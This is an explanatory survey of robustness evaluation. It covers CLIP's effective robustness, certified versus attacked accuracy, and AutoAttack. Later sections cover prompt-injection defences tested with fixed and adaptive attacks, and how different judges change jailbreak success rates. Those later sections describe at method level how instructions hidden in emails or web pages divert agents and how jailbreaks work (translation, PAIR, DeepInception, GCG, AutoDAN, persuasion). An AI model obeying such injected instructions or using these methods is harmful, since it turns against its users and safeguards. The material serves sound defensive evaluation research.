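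$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

where $f'$ is the model with the technique and $f$ the model without it. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.) In the invented example it is −33.3 points. Something similar happens with real models. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of those built on a ResNet-50 averaged −8.5.

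### CLIP with ImageNet as the reference

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. Figures from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) illustrate this for two models with similar image networks. The predictions below use Recht and colleagues' straight-line fit, a rough substitute for the logit fit.

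| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted for ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 62.7% | 64.3% | −1.6 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 52.6% | 46.2% | +6.4 |

CLIP labels ten percentage points fewer of the shifted images correctly but still counts as the more robust model. On ImageNet-R, CLIP is both more robust and more accurate, scoring 60.5% against the standard model's 35.1%. CLIP also leads on ImageNet-A, by 22.8% to 0.8%, but that comparison is hardly fair to a ResNet-50, because the test consists of images that such a model had already misclassified. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less robust than standard models to synthetic changes and adversarial attacks.

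The 2021 paper contains an early sign that the reference matters. Fitting a new final layer to CLIP with ImageNet's labelled training images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while its average accuracy on seven shifted sets fell only slightly. CLIP's advantage in effective robustness almost disappeared, mostly because its higher ImageNet accuracy raised the accuracy predicted for the shifted sets.

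### The reversal

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of using a reference set that resembles CLIP's training data instead. OpenAI's data are private, so they trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. The shifted set was always ImageNet-V2.

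Shi and colleagues also built a YFCC test set with ImageNet's labels. A program searched each picture's tags for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the picture only if exactly one category matched. They then set aside 50 pictures for each category that had at least 100, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 categories. They limited the comparison to categories that appear in all the test sets.

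With ImageNet as the reference, the line for the 13 YFCC models lies above the line for the 36 ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. The YFCC models look more robust because they do better on ImageNet-V2 at the same ImageNet accuracy. With the YFCC test set as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models is mostly higher, so they look more robust, even though the models and their answers on ImageNet-V2 are the same in both comparisons.

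This happens because a model tends to score low on a reference set unlike its training data. The low score lowers the accuracy predicted for the shifted set, so the model's actual accuracy there looks surprisingly good. An invented example with two kinds of photograph, A and B, isolates the effect. The shift again halves the odds, and both models get 60% on the shifted set.

| Invented example | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on shifted set | Effective robustness, reference A | Effective robustness, reference B |
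|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | +17.1 |
| Model trained on B | 60% | 75% | 60% | +17.1 | 0 |

With reference A, the model trained on A has odds of 3 to 1, which halve to 1.5 to 1, or the 60% it achieves. The model trained on B has odds of 1.5 to 1, which halve to 0.75 to 1, or 42.9%, so its 60% looks like a gain of 17.1 points. With reference B, the model trained on A appears to gain 17.1 points and the model trained on B appears to gain nothing.

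The reversal is not specific to CLIP. Shi and colleagues also found it when they compared ImageNet models with models trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures from the previous section. On a shifted version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models looked more robust than the CIFAR-10 models when CIFAR-10 was the reference, and less robust when ImageNet was.

### Predicting from two reference sets

The remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once:

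$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x \,\text{logit}(x) + w_y \,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets. Regression now fits a plane with three parameters instead of a line. In the invented example, any formula that weights A and B equally makes the same prediction for both models, so neither has an advantage.

Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, and separately with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a larger web collection. Each fit also included models trained on mixtures of the two sources being compared. The table shows average effective robustness, in points, over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. ImageNet models can have negative values because each fit includes all the models in the comparison.

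| Comparison | Models | Reference: ImageNet only | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | CLIP on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | CLIP on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

CLIP's lead over the ImageNet models shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7 in the first comparison and from 11.0 points to zero in the second. The predictions also became much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, their average error on ImageNet-R fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

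Adding a second predictor can never make a least-squares fit worse, so it is better to test the plane on models that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues did this with CLIP models that another group had trained on about 400 million LAION images. The models' average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, which strongly supports the remedy, but on ImageNet-R 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained. That remainder may be a real advantage, or the plane may be less accurate at this larger scale, since the models used to fit it had seen far fewer LAION images.

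The remedy requires evaluators to know what each model was trained on, so they cannot apply it directly to OpenAI's CLIP. The remedy also assumes that the two reference sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted set.

Adding a second reference can also change the ranking of models with the same training data. Shi and colleagues ranked their 14 LAION models by effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, first with a LAION reference and then with both references. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.49, so about 68 of the 91 pairs of models changed order. These models differ so little in effective robustness that much of this could be noise, and Shi and colleagues recommend the two-reference measure mainly for models with different training data.

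### Where the advantage comes from

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had already traced CLIP's advantage to its training images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained two kinds of model on them, one with the text and one with category labels. Both followed roughly the same line, so learning from language did not by itself add robustness.

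In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a model on the YFCC pictures without captions, then taught it categories using labels produced by simple word matching. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. They also varied the phrases that CLIP compares with each picture. Some phrases raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would.

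These experiments used ImageNet as the only reference. Fang and colleagues think varied training data make a model more robust, whereas Shi and colleagues think such data make it better on a wider range of pictures, with little robustness left to explain once the reference sets cover that range. The disagreement matters for judging whether CLIP's training method generalises better. It matters less to someone who needs to sort drawings, because CLIP still scores 60.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.1% for the ImageNet model.

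Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed particular training images to test their role. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, stylised or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of them. With the classifiers they extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million stylised ones, such as paintings and sketches, and then trained CLIP models from scratch. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

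| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Stylised test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by stylised | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Effective robustness followed the same pattern. It was similar on natural shifted sets for all the LAION-trained models, including those trained only on stylised images. On stylised sets it varied greatly and was lowest for models trained only on natural images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came from seeing those styles in training. Shi and colleagues' objection applies to the remaining advantage on natural sets, because ImageNet was again the only reference.

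An earlier experiment seemed to rule out this explanation, but it left millions of stylised images in the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP lost little accuracy when training images that closely resembled test images were removed. This took out near-copies of the test sketches, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were stylised.

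The 2021 paper itself reports that CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no similar images, so its training had not prepared it for this test.

### Recent tests of CLIP

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) applies the idea behind effective robustness to particular image features, such as an unusual pose. It uses a model's accuracy on a whole test set to predict its accuracy on the images with each feature. Compared with other models, the 84 CLIP models did better than predicted on six of ten features, including texture and shape, but worse on pose and on objects only partly in view. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to differences in shape, while those trained on OpenAI's collection were more robust to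 differences in pose and background.

Other researchers have questioned whether the shifted test sets still differ from the training data when a model has been trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that standard tests with several styles of picture are too easy for such models, possibly because the training data already cover them. It instead evaluates CLIP by fine-tuning the model on ImageNet and then testing it on larger visual shifts and different categories.

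Another approach is to collect pictures that are hard for CLIP, as ImageNet-A does for a ResNet-50. *SwordBench* (2026) describes one such test set, CounterAnimal, which shows 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP models do markedly worse when the surroundings are uncommon, and the test's creators concluded that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) disputes that backgrounds alone account for the gap.

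Changing the reference set does not always change the result. *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026) sorts 22 image collections by how they differ from what a model can be expected to know, partly by measuring their distance from a reference set. Replacing ImageNet with 10,000 images from a recent version of LAION moved one cut-off from 0.49 to 0.45, but all 22 collections stayed in the same groups. The near and far collections were too widely separated for a moderate change in distance to alter the grouping, and the other sorting measure does not use a reference set.

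## Defences tested with fixed attacks and with attacks adapted to them

The test sets for CLIP are the same for every model, but an attacker can study one particular model and keep changing the attack until it works. Researchers who propose a defence (a measure meant to make a model harder to break) have often tested it only with fixed attacks, chosen without that defence in mind. Many defences that looked strong in such tests have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for a specific defence.

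### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the same reason, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve on the same requests.

A lower bound on robust accuracy takes a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certification, calls a classifier certifiable if a program can compute, for a given input, a radius within which the answer cannot change. One way to get such a radius starts from a limit $L$ on how fast any category's score can change as the picture changes. If the top score leads the runner-up by $m$, a change of size 1 shrinks the lead by at most $2L$, so the answer holds for every change smaller than

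$$r = \frac{m}{2L}$$

With a lead of 2.4 and $L = 2$, the radius is 0.6, which covers the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR images. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius covers the limit is its certified accuracy, and

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{robust}} \le A_{\text{attacked}}$$

The gap between the two outer figures can be wide. $L$ must hold for every picture, so most pictures tolerate larger changes than $r$ suggests. Croce and colleagues left certified scores out of RobustBench because those scores often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

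One classifier of MNIST digits has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% within the L∞ limit of 0.3. Its developers' own attacks had left it at 96.38%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used stronger attacks and reduced this to 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. The eight other MNIST models they attacked all scored 92.9% or lower, so the certified model is provably the most robust of the nine on these images and within this limit. Attack scores alone could not have shown this, because a model's true robust accuracy might be well below its score.

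A certificate guarantees only that the classifier gives similar pictures the same label, which may be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but someone who receives a certificate for a new picture does not know whether the label is correct. An attacker may also have altered the picture before it reached the classifier. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, points out that both clean and attacked inputs can receive certificates, and warns of a false sense of security.

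The proof also covers only changes within the stated limit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exceeded the certified limit with changes people could not see, and the altered pictures still received certificates. Finally, a proof on paper may not describe the program that runs, so *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) extends formal verification to the certifier's code to rule out mistakes in its design and implementation.

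### Forty-nine image classifiers under one procedure

In 2020 most defences for image classifiers had no useful certificate, and their developers relied on attacks they ran themselves. The usual attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient, or how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. If a classifier's scores are extreme enough, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD stalls, even if the classifier could easily be made to mislabel the image.

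Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier for which PGD was ineffective because nearly all its gradients were zero. They divided all the classifier's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers because the highest score stays the highest. This made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate. Without the division, a refined version of PGD with the same weakness left the classifier at 79.67% robust accuracy. A broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

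That broader set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with the same settings for every model. RobustBench later adopted it. Three of the attacks use gradients and one does not, so a defence that only makes gradients unreliable may still fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in eight. For the other, it was 0.03 points higher, and that model's developers had used a search that required much more computation. All nine results for defences with a random component were also lower than reported, seven of them by more than ten points.

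The largest group consisted of 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers under the L∞ limit of 8/255. These are the five with the highest reported scores:

| Place by reported score | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Place under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |

An early adversarially trained model from 2018, which several of the newer defences claimed to beat, rose from 17th place to 10th.

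Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all 25 models, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.36. Most of the disagreement comes from the nine models that lost more than ten points. Without them tau is 0.85, so the developers' own tests put the other 16 in roughly the right order. A weak test raises a score, so a list sorted by reported scores tends to have the worst-tested defences near the top. Someone who picked a defence from the top of this list would have had a four in five chance of choosing one of them.

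### Why RobustBench still asks for adaptive tests

The reported scores were all upper bounds, but some were much looser than others, because each team had chosen its own attacks and settings and some had used only part of the test set. AutoAttack made the scores comparable by running the same attacks on every model, although they were still upper bounds. RobustBench also runs AutoAttack independently of the models' developers.

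A fixed attack is not equally strong against every design. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain a random component, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually hinder standard attacks without adding much real robustness. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for these designs.

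A model can satisfy all three conditions and still get too high a score. One such model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues noticed that the attack without gradients had lowered its accuracy much further than the other three, which is a known warning sign. They ran that attack from 30 starting points instead of one, and the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when this attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below what the others achieved.

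Adaptive attacks can also change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench included MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained classifier. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the classifier without it. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranked it second, behind the original classifier. In another RobustBench table, an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original classifier's 42.66%.

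Developers can adapt attacks to their own defence and still miss the one that breaks it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. This is compatible with the case for AutoAttack, because Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for any new defence.

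### Prompt-injection defences

Evaluators of language models often have less evidence of robustness than an AutoAttack score provides. Many use a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. Researchers have compared such lists with adaptive attacks, for example in studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

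*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated messaging, banking, office and travel tasks. Spotlighting and Sandwiching add markers or reminders around the material. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that look for injections, DataSentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check, and MetaSecAlign is a model with extra training. The fixed test used five attacks on 420 cases each. The adaptive test used 40 cases and six attack methods that revised their injections based on the defended system's responses.

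The table gives attack success rates with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so lower is better.

| Defence | Highest rate, fixed | Highest rate, adaptive | Average rate, fixed | Average rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
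| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Averaged over the seven defences, the highest rate rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points.

PIGuard had the lowest average rate of the seven under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive attacks, and the same reversal occurred with Llama. MetaSecAlign came a close second on the fixed test and first on the adaptive one with both models, so a buyer who picked it from the fixed results would have chosen well among these seven. He and colleagues think defences fail when they have learned to recognise known injections but do not check whether the system's next action serves the user's task.

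He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on all 420 cases. Running every adaptive method on the full set would have taken too many resources, so they chose 40 cases in which the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. An adaptive attack also gets many tries per case. The choice of cases could explain part of the increase in success rates, but probably not most of the increase for PIGuard. On the full set, PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks by nine tenths, from 33.3% to 3.3%. The same proportional cut on 40 cases where every attack worked without a defence would leave a rate of about 10%, far below the 33.8% for adaptive attacks.

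Small differences in the adaptive columns may be due to chance, because with 40 cases a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. PIGuard's average is slightly above that of the undefended model, but the difference is therefore not evidence that PIGuard does harm.

He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check its actions against the user's task. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it at an average rate of 2.9% with Qwen and 3.8% with Llama. These are the best results in the study, but its designers ran the adaptive tests themselves, as the developers of the thirteen broken image defences had done.

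Another team may find a better attack. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested it in *The Attacker Moves Second* with attacks adapted to it and reached 96%. In the study by He and colleagues, the highest attack success rate against MetaSecAlign with Qwen was 25%. The two teams used different cases and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but 25% is clearly not the upper limit of what an attacker can achieve.

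The type of attack also affects comparisons between models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew a reply, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates against the three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), while one-shot persuasion succeeded at widely different rates (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). The figures for Fable 5.1 are less comparable because a different model generated the attacks on it.

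### Which verdict each test supports

| Result | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| A certified accuracy of 93% | At least 93% robust accuracy on these test items, within the stated limit |
| Few fixed attacks succeed | The defence stops most of these attacks |
| More fixed attacks succeed after an update | The update made the model more vulnerable to these attacks |
| Adaptive attacks often succeed | The defence is not robust against an attacker with these resources |
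| Adaptive attacks rarely succeed | The people who tried, with the effort they describe, did not break it |

Fixed tests are better than adaptive ones for checking model updates. Suppose 14 of 420 fixed attacks succeed against one version of a model and 60 succeed against the next. The new version is worse at stopping those attacks, regardless of how it would do against a stronger attacker. With an adaptive test, a change in score may come from the search for attacks rather than the update, and the test takes more resources to repeat. A fall from 60 to 14 on the fixed test would be harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model on those attacks.

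A fixed test can also estimate the risk from unskilled users, if its prompts resemble the ones they copy and paste. Nasr and colleagues, who are very critical of fixed tests, still consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks. But the test's estimate goes out of date quickly, because one skilled person can publish a new attack that anybody can use.

A more fundamental objection is that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume very large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much it costs to break. Real attackers have limited budgets, so a company may reasonably pay for a defence that makes an attack ten times as expensive. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence is not secure in the sense that good encryption is if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of commercially available processors. They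 are right about that, but the cost of an attack still matters to the company.

The objection has less force against the study by He and colleagues. Four of their six adaptive methods had stated budgets of 80 to 260 queries per case, which is within reach of a determined amateur. He and colleagues also recorded how many rounds successful attacks took. With Qwen, the median was 19 against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. A round means something different for each attack method, so these medians are only a rough guide to effort.

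## Jailbreak tests: the same answers scored by different judges

A jailbreak's attack success rate can change with the judge even if the model's answers stay the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when a keyword rule judged the answers, but on 2.7% when a language model with written scoring instructions judged them.

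### What each judge looks for

The simplest judge is a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it detects only refusals in familiar wording. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The response instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children, but a keyword rule scored it as a successful jailbreak because it did not open with a standard refusal.

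Trained classifiers learn from answers that people have labelled or compared. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of 400 harmful requests, comes with one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that this classifier reads a description of the forbidden behaviour together with the answer, and predicts whether the answer is an instance of that behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier trained instead on pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness.

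A general language model can also act as a judge if it gets written instructions. A common set, StrongREJECT, asks whether the answer refuses the request, how specific it is and how convincing it is, the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

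Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts, while one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not. Under its instructions, the judge must treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, even if it contains no apology. The judge does not have to check whether the information is correct, so a confidently written recipe that would not work can get full marks.

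Researchers usually check other judges against human labels, but human labellers also need a definition of what counts as harmful. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, as well as instructions that would fail in practice, as long as the model attempted to comply.

An invented set of four answers to a request for a phishing email shows how far these definitions can differ:

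| Answer | No refusal phrase | Tries to comply | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | No | No | No |
| The request itself, translated | Yes | No | No |
| A clumsy email that would fool nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
| A polished email from a fake bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 50% | 25% |

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They used 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, so each attack was tested on 150 request-model pairs. They scored the answers with a keyword rule, the preference-trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B, a larger language model given the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models.

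| Attack | How it works | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sends the request in four less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | A second model keeps revising the request | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | The target model itself rephrases the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | Hides the request in a layered science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
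| GCG | Adds a computed string of characters | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Breeds prompts with a genetic algorithm | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | Rewords the request with persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | Puts 20 examples of harmful compliance before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The keyword rule and the language model rank the attacks in largely opposite orders. They disagree on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks, and Kendall's tau is −0.46. Translation ranks first under the keyword rule and last under the language model, while persuasion rises from seventh to first.

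Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains the translation result. Asked for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, for example, Vicuna returned a garbled version of the request. The keyword rule counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, while the language model gives them zero because they contain nothing that would help the user. The language model also scored the answers in all four languages and kept the best, so the low rate is not due to an unlucky choice of language.

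The classifier counted 40 of these 50 answers as successes, but only 19 of the 50 were not translations. It must therefore have counted at least 21 translations as harmful answers, the same mistake the keyword rule made.

None of the three judges is always the strictest. The classifier gives DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while the language model gives it 37.3%. For persuasion on Vicuna, the keyword rule gives 92% and the language model gives 100%. So for at least four requests, every answer contained a refusal phrase, but the language model still rated one of them specific and convincing, which can happen when a model apologises and then helps anyway.

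Verdicts on the models also change with the judge. The rewriting attack succeeds against Qwen3-8B 100% of the time according to the keyword judge, 8% according to the classifier and 4% according to the language model. If a model had to keep the success rate below 5% to pass, Qwen3-8B would fail under the first two judges and pass under the third. Under PAIR, Llama 2 is the most vulnerable of the three models according to the classifier, at 60%, and the least vulnerable according to the language model, at 8%.

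But the overall order of the models is the same under all three judges. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna is the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. The averages still differ greatly between judges, from 27.5% to 86.8% for Vicuna and from 10.0% to 44.8% for Llama 2.

The study has no independent human labels for these answers, so it cannot measure any judge's error rate. The three judges scored answers from the same pool, but a separate scoring model chose which answer the classifier saw, which may explain part of the disagreement. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it may be biased towards answers to prompts it helped to produce. Persuasion ranks first under this judge, as this bias would predict, but PAIR ranks only sixth. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance. Chance could explain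 the gap between 36.7% and 37.3%, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 144 successes and 4.

### How judge errors distort the rate

Suppose a definition of harm is fixed and a share $\alpha$ of a model's answers is harmful under it. A judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, the flagged answers consist of $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ harmful ones and $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$ harmless ones, so

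$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge with the same accuracy on two systems can still make one look safer. In their example, half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it is expected to label 46% of system A's answers harmful and 60% of system B's. System A's error rates follow from these figures. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an accuracy of 80% means that TPR minus FPR is 0.6, and a rate of 46% means that their sum is 0.92.

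| For every 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |

The judge mostly misses harm on A and mostly raises false alarms on B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

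If both error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for B, both 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from answers that people have labelled.

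*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction only works if the judge does better than random guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. If the two are close, the small denominator makes the result unstable. With a difference of 0.1, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. The labels may also come from the wrong model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them, which is not true in the example of A and B. An impossible result is a warning sign. For example, if the judge reports a rate of 10% and the correction uses system A's error rates, including its FPR of 16%, the corrected rate is −10%.

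Even with labels from the right model, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an evaluator estimates A's error rates from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, the corrected rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 500 of each, the margin falls to about four points. Neither margin includes the uncertainty in the reported rate.

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues use it, as does *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers the judge missed. For system A, 38 of 46 flagged answers are harmful, so the precision is 82.6% and the corrected rate is 38%, while the true rate is 50%.

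Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a safer model gives harmful answers only 5% of the time and the judge has the same TPR and FPR as on A. The judge then flags 19% of the answers, and only a fifth of those are harmful. An evaluator who multiplied the 19% by the earlier precision of 82.6% would get 15.7%, more than three times the true rate. The formula with TPR and FPR gives the correct 5%.

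### Judges compared with people

Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers from the HarmBench validation set. The last column gives the attack success rate under each judge, calculated from the published error figures. By majority vote, the human labelers rated about 45% of the answers harmful.

| Judge | Precision | TPR | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
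| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three language models are small and old, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do. The classifier also has an advantage, since its developers built this set to validate it. But many researchers use small open models as judges because they are cheap. Multiplying by precision would make the Qwen2.5 results slightly worse, because nearly all the errors are missed harm.

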